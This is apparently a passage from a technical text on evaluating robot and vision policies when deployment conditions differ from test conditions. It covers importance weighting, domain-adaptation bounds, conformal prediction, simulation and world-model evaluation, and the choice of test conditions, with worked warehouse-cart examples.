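A test with chosen disturbances measures sensitivity, meaning how much each disturbance lowers the success rate. The success rate in deployment also depends on how often each disturbance occurs, just as the cart's miss rate depended on how many of its encounters were in dim light. The benchmark doesn't measure those frequencies. Suppose π0.5's simulated rates held for a physical robot, so that it succeeded in 93.3% of ordinary trials and in none with a displaced camera. In a workshop where someone knocks the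 camera out of place before one trial in a thousand, and everything else stays ordinary, the robot would succeed 93.2% of the time. If this happened before one trial in five, the rate would be 74.6%. The benchmark's average success rate for changes made before a trial is 66.7%, lower than the rate in either workshop.

Any average over disturbances weights them somehow, even if nobody chose the weights with a workplace in mind. Zhou and colleagues test 22 changes made before a trial. Eight concern the arrangement and shape of objects, and only one concerns timing. MolmoAct2 beats LingBot-VA in their average, by 71.2% to 68.7%. Weighting their six categories equally would put LingBot-VA ahead, by about 76% to 66%, because LingBot-VA copes with the timing change and MolmoAct2 doesn't.

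To estimate a robot's success rate in deployment, evaluators therefore have to find out how often each condition occurs and weight the test results accordingly. They also need to know how often conditions occur together, since two changes that are harmless separately may cause failures in combination. The tests also have to cover every condition the robot will meet in deployment. None of the 42 changes places a mirror beside the robot, for example, so no weighting of those results can predict how well it will work near one.

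## Can a test result be corrected for a change in conditions?

Evaluators who know how working conditions differ from test conditions can sometimes recalculate an old result instead of running a new test. Statisticians call this method importance weighting. The 7.6% miss rate for the cart in a dim warehouse was calculated this way.

### Weighting each test picture

Let e(x) be 1 if the classifier misses the person in picture x, and 0 if it doesn't. The miss rate at work is the average of e(x) over the deployment distribution D, which the evaluators haven't sampled. Dividing and multiplying by the test probability T(x) turns it into an average over the distribution they have sampled:

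err_D(f) = Σ D(x) e(x) = Σ T(x) · [D(x) / T(x)] · e(x)

To estimate the right-hand side, evaluators count each test picture w(x) = D(x)/T(x) times instead of once. Dim light made up 5% of the test encounters but makes up 60% of those at work, so each dim picture counts 0.60/0.05, or 12, times. Each bright picture counts 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, times. The 19 misses in bright light then count as 8 and the 12 in dim light as 144, for a total of 152 misses in 2,000 pictures, or 7.6%.

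The corrected figure is much less precise than the original, because twelve pictures supply 95% of it. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use a common rule of thumb for the loss, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

For the cart, the formula gives 2,000² / (1,900 × 0.42² + 100 × 12²), or about 271. A random sample of 271 encounters at work would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin here is closer to 4 because most of the misses are in the heavily weighted pictures, which the formula doesn't account for because it depends only on the weights.

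The cart's evaluators could calculate the weights because they had recorded the lighting. Without that record, they could have estimated the weights from unlabelled pictures by training a second classifier to tell test pictures from work pictures, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives a picture a probability p of coming from work, the picture's weight is p/(1 − p). A classifier that used only the lighting would put p at 60/65 for a dim picture, which again gives a weight of 12.

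With whole camera images this can easily go wrong. A new scratch on the lens would mark every work picture, so the second classifier could separate the two groups perfectly and give every test picture a weight near zero, even if the scratch made no difference to recognising people. In an experiment with only five input variables, Tibshirani and colleagues found that one type of classifier gave a probability of exactly 1, and so an infinite weight, in about 2% of cases, so they capped the probabilities at 0.99. They also suggest using a simpler variable where possible. If only the lighting has changed, the weights depend on the lighting alone, as in the calculation above. This assumes that dim pictures at work resemble dim pictures in the test, which may not be true if the test's dim pictures were all taken at dusk and the warehouse is dim because of broken lamps.

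### Where weighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for kinds of pictures that are missing from the test. If a tenth of the cart's encounters are in complete darkness and the test has none, T(x) is zero for those encounters, so they have no usable weight. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test. Evaluators who know the exact weights can detect when this condition fails, because the weights should average 1 over the test pictures and here would average only 0.9. This check does not work if evaluators rescale estimated weights to average 1.

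Weighting by inputs also fails when the correct answers change. The waste-sorting robot made no errors on cartons in its test, so any weighted average of those results gives an error rate of zero. The estimate stays at zero after the city starts recycling cartons, even though the robot's test answers for them would now be wrong.

### When people become more common

For prior shift, the weights are D(y)/T(y). The Christmas hiring raised the share of pictures with a person from 2% to 20%. Each picture with a person therefore gets a weight of 10, and each empty one gets 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82. In the test of 100,000 pictures, the 31 misses then count as 310 and the 980 false stops as 800, so the combined error rate rises from 1.01% to 1.11%.

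Evaluators don't need labels to find the new share of people. Write q for that share, m for the miss rate and a for the false-stop rate. The classifier outputs "person" on a share of pictures equal to

s = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a

We know from the test that m = 1.55% and a = 1%, and we can read s from the cart's log. If the log shows "person" on 20.5% of pictures, solving for q gives 20%. This works only if the temporary staff look like the people in the test. If they are harder to recognise, the test's value of m doesn't apply to them, and the calculated q is wrong.

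### A bound that covers any change

Weighting requires evaluators to assume what kind of change has happened. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that requires no such assumption. It comes from research on domain adaptation, which means training a rule in one set of conditions for use in another. With T for the test conditions and D for deployment, the limit is

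err_D(f) ≤ err_T(f) + ½d + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The first term is the rule's error under the test conditions. Any two rules in f's class disagree on some fraction of test pictures and some fraction of work pictures, and the second term, ½d, is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. Evaluators can measure it on m unlabelled pictures from each source. The third term allows for chance in that sample, and contains the VC dimension v of the class and the accepted probability δ that the limit fails. Finally, λ is the lowest sum of test error and work error that any single rule in the class can achieve.

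The proof uses h*, the rule that achieves λ. In deployment, f's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which f and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than in the test. In the test, f and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

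The bound's numerical value is seldom useful. A large class of neural networks probably contains two rules that agree on bright pictures and differ on dim ones. These rules would disagree on 5% of the cart's test encounters and 60% of those at work. This makes ½d at least 0.55 and puts the limit on the cart's miss rate above 56%, although the actual rate is 7.6%. The sampling term is a bigger problem, because with a VC dimension of one million, evaluators would need about 670 million pictures from each source just to bring that term below 100%. They also can't calculate λ without labelled pictures from work, which they could use to measure the miss rate directly.

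*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) tested existing generalization bounds on image classification tasks and found all of them vacuous, meaning too loose to guarantee anything. Newer theory tightened the bounds considerably. When the original and new conditions overlapped, the tightest bound that could be estimated in practice used importance weighting.

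The bound does show where the loss of accuracy comes from. When the city starts recycling cartons, the pictures stay the same, so d is zero, but no rule can be right about cartons both before and after the change. If cartons are 10% of the items, λ is at least 10%, which matches the new error rate of a robot that was perfect before the change.

### The worst case within a stated distance

Evaluators can instead assume a limit on how much conditions change, without specifying how they change. They choose a maximum distance from the test distribution and report the highest error rate that any distribution within that distance would produce. Statisticians call this a distributionally robust estimate.

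The bound depends on how the distance between T and D is measured. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that T and D give to any set of situations. If it is at most ρ, then in the worst case D moves a probability of ρ from pictures the classifier gets right to pictures it gets wrong, so the miss rate is at most err_T(f) + ρ. For the cart and a ρ of 5%, that is 6.55%. Another approach assumes that no situation is more than Γ times as common at work as in the test. Misses are then at most Γ times as common too, so the miss rate is at most Γ × err_T(f). The cart's change in lighting just satisfies a Γ of 12, which gives 18.6%. A Γ of 2 would give 3.1%, which is falsely reassuring because the change in lighting is too large for that assumption.

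Evaluators can't choose the limit from the test data, because the limit concerns conditions outside the test. Pictures from work are of limited help because, as Ben-David and colleagues note, nobody can accurately estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Total variation is also a poor guide to harm. Repainting the warehouse walls would alter every picture and could put the total variation at 100% without causing any extra misses, but overalls that make the classifier miss everyone who wears them might appear in only 1% of encounters.

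A limit that somebody at the site can check is usually more informative. The worst-case miss rate is about 7.6% if the warehouse manager is confident that no more than 60% of encounters will be in dim light, and about 12%, the miss rate in dim light, if the manager can't set a limit. Both figures are as rough as the dim-light miss rate, and neither covers changes other than lighting.

### Conformal prediction

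The methods so far correct an overall error rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, instead puts a range around each answer. Suppose the cart also estimates how far away a person is. Its engineers compare its estimates with measured distances on 99 pictures kept out of training, and find that the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres. The cart then reports every new estimate as plus or minus 0.4 metres, and the range contains the true distance at least 90% of the time.

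This works because the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have occurred in is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The argument holds even if the cart's estimates are poor, although the ranges will then be wide. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but a new picture from a dim warehouse is not exchangeable with old pictures from a bright warehouse.

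Even without any shift, the 90% is an average over all pictures. If one picture in twenty is dim, the range could contain the true distance in 93% of bright pictures but only 33% of dim ones, and the overall figure would still be 90%. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, a method can promise 90% for practically every individual input, whatever the distribution, only if its ranges are infinitely long on average.

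Their own contribution is a weighted version for covariate shift. The engineers sort the old errors as before, but they add up importance weights instead of counting pictures, and stop at the error where the running sum reaches 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new picture's weight, which is added last because its error is unknown. Suppose 94 of the 99 old pictures were bright and 5 were dim, with the cart's weights of 0.42 and 12. Their weights add up to 99.6. A new dim picture raises the total to 111.6, and 90% of that is 100.4, which is more than the old pictures' combined weight. The range is therefore infinite, because five dim pictures are too few to support a 90% claim about dim light. With ten times as many pictures in the same proportions, the range becomes finite.

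Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift, and 82.2% of the time after the researchers resampled the data to create one. Using the correct weights raised this to 90.8%, and using weights estimated from unlabelled data raised it to 91.0%. With weighting, the results varied more between random splits of the data, by as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size. The case was favourable because the inputs had only five variables and the researchers had built the shift so that the relation between inputs and answers stayed the same.

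Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) uses examples from the new conditions to allow the correct answers to change too. The weighted method also assumes that the deployment distribution doesn't depend on the data already collected. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers shifts over several steps that depend on this data. Retraining a policy on its own trials can produce such a shift.

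### A robot that can decline to act

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) used a method related to conformal prediction to decide when a simulated robot should not act. Some policies generate several candidate actions and carry out whichever scores best, even if all of them are unsafe. Here, they made eight candidates by adding random noise to the policy's proposed action. They classed an action as unsafe mainly when the contact force exceeded a limit based on expert demonstrations. When the robot always acted, 8.6% of its actions were unsafe.

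Singh and colleagues trained a small network to predict which actions would be unsafe. They then used separate calibration decisions to set the highest predicted risk at which the robot may act, aiming for an unsafe rate of at most 5%. When conditions did not change, the robot acted in 78% of decisions and the median unsafe rate was 2.7%. The rate was at most 5% in 86% of random splits of the data.

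The median unsafe rate also stayed below 5% after three changes, including unfamiliar objects and a different set of tasks. This is an experimental finding, not a guarantee, because the theory doesn't cover those changes. The median rose above 5% when noise exceeded 0.20, the highest level used in calibration. It was 5.4% at 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. At 0.25 the robot acted in 84% of decisions, more than before, so the predictor had not detected the added danger. When the researchers trained the predictor on seven tasks and tested it on three others, the median rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. All three are above the 5% limit, although the researchers count the first two as successes.

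The guarantee is weaker than the paper claims. The theorem is about the share of the robot's executed actions that are unsafe, but the calibration limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot does nothing. If the robot acts in 78% of decisions, a 5% limit across all decisions allows up to 6.4% of its executed actions to be unsafe.

Disagreement between the candidate actions, a plausible sign that a policy is unsure, had almost no correlation with safety here. Its correlation with the amount of noise the researchers had added was 0.98.

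### Predicting errors without labels

A deployed robot collects pictures easily, but people have to label them, so evaluators would like to predict the new error rate from unlabelled pictures alone. Garg and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general, even for someone who knows the complete test distribution and the complete distribution of inputs in deployment. Predicting the error rate of an arbitrary classifier requires further assumptions that determine how likely each answer is for each input in deployment. Anyone who knew these probabilities could also write down the best possible classifier, so predicting a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best one.

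The same record of outputs from the cart is consistent with different error rates. After Christmas the cart outputs "person" on 20.5% of pictures, up from 2.9%. If the only change is that there are more people about, the combined error rate is 1.1%, as calculated above. If instead the cart has a new route past more person-like shapes, both people and hanging coats, and a third of its stops are false, as in the test, the combined error rate is 6.8%. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which even the full distribution of inputs is the same under both kinds of shift, so a method that gives the right error for covariate shift must give the wrong one for label shift.

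They nevertheless propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. Evaluators set a threshold so that the share of test pictures scoring below it equals the test error rate. If that rate is 1%, then 1% of test pictures score below the threshold. If 4% of the pictures from deployment score below the same threshold, evaluators predict a 4% error rate there. On new photographs collected in the manner of ImageNet, the best version's predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. On four collections whose categories included kinds of thing missing from the training data, such as new breeds of dog, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. A classifier can be confident but wrong about something it was never trained on, and the method cannot detect this.

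### Predicting a robot's failures from edited pictures

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict a policy's success rate under new conditions before any robot had met them. Red teaming means searching deliberately for a system's weaknesses. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

1. Evaluators take camera pictures from the start of ordinary trials and choose a change, such as blue lighting or a person near the table.
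2. An image generator edits each picture to show the change. A second model discards edits that don't match the instruction.
3. The policy converts each edited picture into its internal representation, a long list of numbers. The evaluators measure how far this is from the nearest representations of ordinary pictures.
4. They flag a picture as anomalous if the distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the share of ordinary pictures flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
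5. The predicted success rate is the share of edited pictures not flagged.

The researchers checked the predictions for two grasping policies under twelve changes, with over 500 trials on a physical robot arm. Both policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. For one policy, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART predicted which of these two changes would matter, which was hard to guess in advance. Across all twelve changes, its predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The correlations between the predicted and actual rankings of the changes were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively.

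Majumdar and colleagues say that noise would cause errors of roughly this size with about 20 trials per condition. That is reasonable for the first policy, but chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, so it doesn't fully explain the errors for the second policy. Step 5 also assumes that failures rise in line with anomalies, which the threshold guarantees only in ordinary conditions. The evidence therefore supports using RoboART to decide which conditions to test first, but not using its predicted rates in place of tests.

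The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the method predicted the worst performance for one policy, then trained the policy further on them. Its success rates in those conditions rose to two to seven times their earlier level. They also rose by a factor of two to five under other lighting and table colours, where the researchers had collected no new data.

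RoboART works only for changes that a camera can show and an image generator can draw. When it changed the lighting, it left the old shadows in the pictures, and it sometimes gave an object different shapes in the overhead and wrist camera images. A heavier object that looks the same produces the same picture, so the predicted success rate would not change even if the gripper kept dropping it. A physics simulator can vary an object's weight, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of physical trials to correct the results of many simulated ones.

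## Can simulation stand in for deployment conditions?

A simulator computes how the surroundings respond to a robot's actions and what the robot's sensors would then record. It can run far more trials than physical robots can. According to Understanding Robots, the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that runs about seven times faster than real time on one consumer graphics card. Evaluators can also repeat a simulated scene with only one object moved, or put a simulated person in the robot's path without endangering anyone.

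The drawback is the simulation gap, which is the difference between a rule's results in simulation and its results in the matching physical situations.

### Contact, appearance and people

Small differences in friction, weight or gripper position can decide whether a grasp succeeds, and simulators only approximate these. Li and colleagues set each object's friction according to its material and gave most objects a uniform density. When they copied the stiffness and damping settings from the real arm's controller, the simulated arm strayed from the recorded path and missed a drinks can, so they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and searched for the settings that best reproduced the real arm's movements.

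Policies can also depend on visual details that people ignore. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded in SIMPLER when the simulated arm had its default colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one set of colours taken from the real arm. Li and colleagues also pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and projected real textures onto them. On drawer tasks, the simulated ranking of the policies was no more accurate with only some of these changes than with none, and one combination made it less accurate.

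People are harder still to simulate. *Lessons Learned from Large-Scale Mobile Robot Deployments in Warehouse Environments*, by Elliott, Raimbert and colleagues, explains what went wrong with the Fetch Robotics simulation in which workers always walked to the nearest robot. The robots drove to the shelves and waited for workers to load items onto them. Real workers headed for clusters of robots, even passing single robots on the way, because they could pick more items with less walking. The engineers noticed the mistake when they compared simulated and real results for the same orders and watched the workers. They had been using the simulator to improve the software that assigns orders to robots, which was not a learned rule, but tests of a learned rule would be just as misleading if the simulated workers behaved unrealistically. In later deployments, the company could give workers displays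 that directed them to specific places, which made their behavior more predictable.

### What a simulator might predict

Developers might use a simulator to rank policies, identify hard conditions, or estimate success rates. A simulator that underestimated every success rate by 20 percentage points would still rank policies and conditions correctly, but its success rates would be wrong.

Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. One is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. The other, which Li and colleagues introduced, is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For n policies with real success rates R₁ to Rₙ, it is

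MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies really succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of trials. If the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or 0.03. If it swaps the last two instead, the MMRV is 0.30, because it has confused a good policy with a poor one. Neither measure changes if every simulated rate is 20 points too low.

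### Ranking policies

SIMPLER ranked policies well. For six policies on three groups of tasks, its average correlation with real success was 0.92 and its average MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the same policies by their errors on held-out demonstrations gave a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. The six policies were fairly easy to rank, because three of them were the same policy at different stages of training, including one from near the start.

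Since then, many researchers have turned to world models, which here means neural networks that generate the next camera pictures from the current ones and the robot's commands. The policy responds to the generated pictures with its next action, the network generates the result, and the cycle repeats. Researchers don't have to build three-dimensional models of objects or specify their friction, but the network can generate events that could not happen in reality.

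In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 in this way and checked it against more than 1,600 physical trials. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy in familiar conditions. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between results in its world model and in real trials. It used only 20 real trials per policy, which gives a measured success rate near 50% a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the physical trials.

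*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.983, in a comparison of six policies over 90 matched sessions. However, its world model received the first picture and each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies did not react to the generated pictures. The result shows that the model can predict where known actions lead, but the study did not test policies that choose their actions from generated pictures. In that case, an early mistake in the pictures could change everything that follows.

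Rankings can also depend on how evaluators run the world model. Video generators typically refine each picture in several steps, and using fewer steps saves computing time. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models run with only two steps placed the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on known policies may also misrank a new one if it reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the generated pictures.

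*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a video world model's quality as an evaluator depends mainly on how faithfully it follows the robot's actions over a long episode, and less on how realistic its pictures look over a short one. The study compared seven models using 324,000 generated segments, chained into episodes of 20 to 30 segments each.

### Finding the hard conditions

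Li and colleagues changed the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and surrounding objects, both in the SIMPLER simulator and on a real robot. In both, moving the camera or changing the table's texture lowered success the most, while new lighting and extra objects had little effect. The simulator also reproduced the difference between plain and patterned tables. Plain new colours lowered success by an average of 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while patterned ones lowered it by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation.

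In simulation, Octo-Base was much more sensitive to the colours of the robot arm than another policy, RT-1-X. The researchers also predicted that this difference would appear on the real robot, then tested the prediction by wrapping the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base was again more sensitive. This is stronger evidence than agreement on conditions they had already tested, although it concerns only one kind of change.

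The Gemini Robotics Team edited the first image of a scene to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and then built the same scenes physically. The world model correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86 for one policy, but with so few conditions a figure that high could arise by chance. The generated videos also showed how the policy failed, such as by reaching for a familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

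The team used the same method to search for dangerous behaviour around hazards such as knives, and reproduced some of what it found on physical robots. This use requires less of the simulator than the other uses, because evaluators can check each suspected danger separately. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the world model may fail to generate the event that would cause harm.

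### Predicting the success rate

Simulated success rates are less reliable than simulated rankings. On the drawer tasks, SIMPLER's rates differed from the real ones by an average of 13.6 percentage points with all the visual corrections and 27.2 without them. Li and colleagues say they aimed to preserve the ranking of policies, not to reproduce their behaviour exactly.

The errors don't all go in the same direction, so developers can't correct for them by subtracting a standard amount. The Veo model's success rates were lower than the real ones. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, although that comparison used five real trials per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that world models often showed failed grasps as successes, which inflates the scores of poor policies most. Its own model reduced the average error from 12.9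 to 7.1 points, but *DreamTrue* measured that error against a physics simulator instead of a real robot, so it leaves out any gap between the simulator and reality. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) also concludes that predicted and real success rates don't always match, but finds the predictions useful for ranking.

A close match between averages can also hide errors. In one experiment by Badithela and colleagues, a policy's average score was 82.5% in reality and 82.0% in the matching simulated trials, yet the correlation between individual results was only 0.59. The simulator scored the policy too low in some cases and too high in others, and the errors happened to cancel. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes comparing the robot's movements as well as its success rates.

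### Correcting simulation with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, doesn't require the simulator's success rate to be right. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. SureSim works as follows:

1. Evaluators draw a large number of environments at random from the conditions they care about. An environment might be a particular object in a particular starting position.
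2. They build a simulated copy of each environment and run the policy in all the copies.
3. They choose some of the environments at random and run physical trials there too, which gives them pairs of real and simulated results.
4. They average the real result minus the simulated one over the pairs. This is the correction term.
5. They add the correction to the average simulated result and compute a confidence interval for the sum.

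With n pairs and N further simulations, the simplest version of the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

Here Y is a real result and f is a simulated one. The first sum covers the further simulations and the second covers the pairs. If simulated results are too favorable by the same average amount in both groups, the excess cancels.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 65% of 40 physical trials and in 80% of the 40 matching simulations. The correction is −15 points. If it succeeds in 78% of 1,000 further simulations, the estimate is 78 − 15, or 63%. (SureSim's main version averages all 1,040 simulations, which gives 63.1%.)

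The margin of error depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. The following two sets of results each contain 26 real and 32 simulated successes, so both give an estimate of 63%.

| Results of the 40 pairs | Both succeed | Only the simulation succeeds | Only the real trial succeeds | Both fail | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicts well | 26 | 6 | 0 | 8 | ±11 points |
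| Simulator predicts almost nothing | 21 | 11 | 5 | 3 | ±19 points |

The 40 physical trials alone would give a margin of error of about 15 points. Adding a good simulator narrows it to 11, but a useless one widens it to 19. The margin widens because the differences between paired real and simulated results then vary more than the real results do. Even with a good simulator, running a million more simulations would barely help, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 pairs.

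These margins use an ordinary approximation. SureSim computes its interval with a betting method like the one in *Beyond Binary Success*, and the interval's stated confidence holds for any number of trials. An imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average, and SureSim excludes the values against which the gambler wins too much.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a physical robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They measured how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulated ones, the 90% interval was 16 percentage points wide, compared with 18.7 from the physical trials alone. Getting an equally narrow interval without simulation would have taken about 80 physical trials instead of 60, so SureSim reduced the number of physical trials needed by about 25%.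 The reduction was about 20% for a version of the policy π0 trained on seven objects.

In another test of π0, SureSim didn't help. When the researchers left out one difficult starting position, the policy's average real score rose to 98.3%, and the correlation between real and simulated results fell from 0.59 to −0.05. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position was hard, but it could not predict which of the remaining trials would fail. The differences between paired real and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real scores, so simulation could only add noise. This is a serious limitation for reliability testing, because a policy good enough to deploy should have few failures left to predict.

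### The conditions come from outside the simulator

SureSim's guarantee assumes that evaluators draw all environments independently from the distribution they want to learn about. If they want a success rate for deployment, they have to draw from the deployment distribution.

The physical experiments met this condition only approximately. The additional simulated objects came from a digital library, and the researchers kept those that resembled the real ones. In the test with all four starting positions, π0 averaged 82.0% on simulated copies of the real objects but 77.2% on the library's objects. The corrected estimate is about 78%, while the physical trials averaged 82.5%. Chance may explain part of the difference. But if the library's objects are harder to pick up, the estimate applies to a mixture that includes them, rather than to the toy kitchen items on the table.

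The warehouse cart's engineers would face the same problem. Before simulating the cart's encounters with people, they have to decide what share of these happen in dim light. Even a perfect simulator will give a miss rate of about 1.5% if they choose 5%, as in the original test, and about 7.6% if they choose 60%. Running more simulations makes either figure more precise, but the engineers still have to find out in the warehouse which share is right.

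Before deployment, Elliott and colleagues collected several weeks of real orders from the customer, ran them through the simulator, and reproduced the mix of item locations, sizes and weights in a smaller test warehouse. This made the test orders realistic, but the orders contained no information about how workers choose between robots, so the data could not have corrected the nearest-robot assumption.

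### Rebuilding and varying recorded cases

Developers can also start from a recording of a robot at work. MazraehKhatiri's doctoral thesis, *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2026), describes a program called Surrealist that does this with drone flight logs. The program places an obstacle in the simulator, flies a simulated drone past it and compares the path with the recorded one. It then repeatedly moves, resizes or rotates the obstacle, keeping the changes that bring the two paths closer together.

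The thesis tests this on a real flight past a cargo container. From one starting arrangement, the search reduced the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths, a measure of how far apart they get, from 6.87 metres to 1.14. By another measure, the simulated flight was almost as close to the real one as repeated runs of the same simulation were to each other. But ten repetitions of the search ended with different obstacles that produced nearly the same path. A matching path therefore doesn't prove that the program has rebuilt the real scene, and the drone might behave differently in two such reconstructions if its route or software changed.

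Surrealist can also search for variations that bring the drone as close as possible to an obstacle. The published search started from a hand-made scene, not the rebuilt flight, and in that scene the simulated drone stayed at least 3.36 metres from the obstacles. After Surrealist moved a second obstacle, the drone crashed in 25% of repeated runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. Manual testing could easily have missed that arrangement.

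ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, adapted the method to compare navigation software. On scenes that the search had made difficult, one experimental program completed 40.3% of its missions and an improved one completed 71.2%. The company's engineers reported that the tests exposed faults their manual methods had missed, and they made the tests a required check before each release. Neither percentage estimates how often the robot would complete a mission in a factory, because the search was designed to produce difficult scenes. If the search found those scenes by running the weaker program, the comparison also favours the improved one, whose own weaknesses might lie in scenes that the search did not cover.

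## How should test conditions be chosen?

ANYbotics tested its navigation software on scenes chosen for their difficulty. The same software would have had higher completion rates on easier scenes. Evaluators therefore have to decide what they want to claim before they choose where, when and with what to test a robot.

### From a stated domain to a list

Choosing test conditions starts with the robot's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The term comes from the self-driving car industry. For the warehouse cart, the domain might be one logistics company's indoor warehouses with dry concrete floors and aisles at least two metres wide, during any shift and around both staff and visitors. It would exclude cold stores, where the camera lens fogs.

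A domain defines which conditions are included but not how often each occurs. For example, "any shift" covers both a warehouse that never works at night and one that works mostly at night. To estimate a miss rate, evaluators also need a sampling frame, a list they can draw from at random. The company's property register can supply the sites, its shift calendar the times, its stock database the objects and its staff roster the users. These lists have gaps, such as visitors and contract cleaners who aren't on the roster. A random draw can't pick anyone missing from the list, so the evaluators have to extend the list or narrow their claim to what it covers.

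Nobody can list next month's encounters between carts and people in advance, so evaluators can draw places and periods at random and include every encounter in them. This gives each encounter the same chance of selection. If they took only the first ten encounters from each period, encounters from quiet periods would be overrepresented. The rule under test must also not affect which encounters are recorded. If the cart saved pictures only when its classifier output "person", the saved pictures would include none of the people it missed.

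Evaluators who set up scenes by hand have to decide which features to vary. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist. It starts from a task such as "put carrot on plate" and classifies each change to the task by what the change alters: the first camera image (visual), the instruction (semantic) or the actions an expert would take (behavioural). Moving the carrot alters both the image and the actions. The taxonomy divides the seven possible combinations of these types into 22 axes, such as camera viewpoint, rephrased instructions and hidden properties of an object, like its weight or friction. Only two of the 15 earlier benchmarks, data sets and lines of policy research it compares had varied a hidden property.

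Gao and colleagues then tested three policies on four tasks and 55 changed versions of them, covering 13 of the axes. Success on one kind of change was a poor guide to success on another. The average correlation was 0.84 between two visual axes but 0.02 between axes from different categories. These correlations come from few policies, with five trials per condition, and even five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

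They advise researchers to give less priority to purely visual changes other than viewpoint, because policies already cope better with these. The developers of a particular robot shouldn't rely on this, because a reflective tabletop, which is a purely visual change, nearly eliminated one policy's successes in Liu and colleagues' simulations. Their advice on language is safer because it depends on the robot's domain. For example, a robot that accepts only a few fixed commands doesn't need tests with free wording.

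### Random and stratified sampling

The way evaluators pick conditions from the list determines what they can claim afterwards.

| Method | Claim it can support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Success rate across the listed conditions, with a margin of error | Few or no trials in rare conditions |
| Stratified sampling with weights | The same, plus a rate for each chosen group | Needs the correct share of each group |
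| Pairwise coverage | If every trial succeeds, no listed pair of settings always causes failure | No success rate, and many combinations of three settings untested |
| Failure search | The robot can fail in the conditions found | No success rate, and no proof that other conditions are safe |

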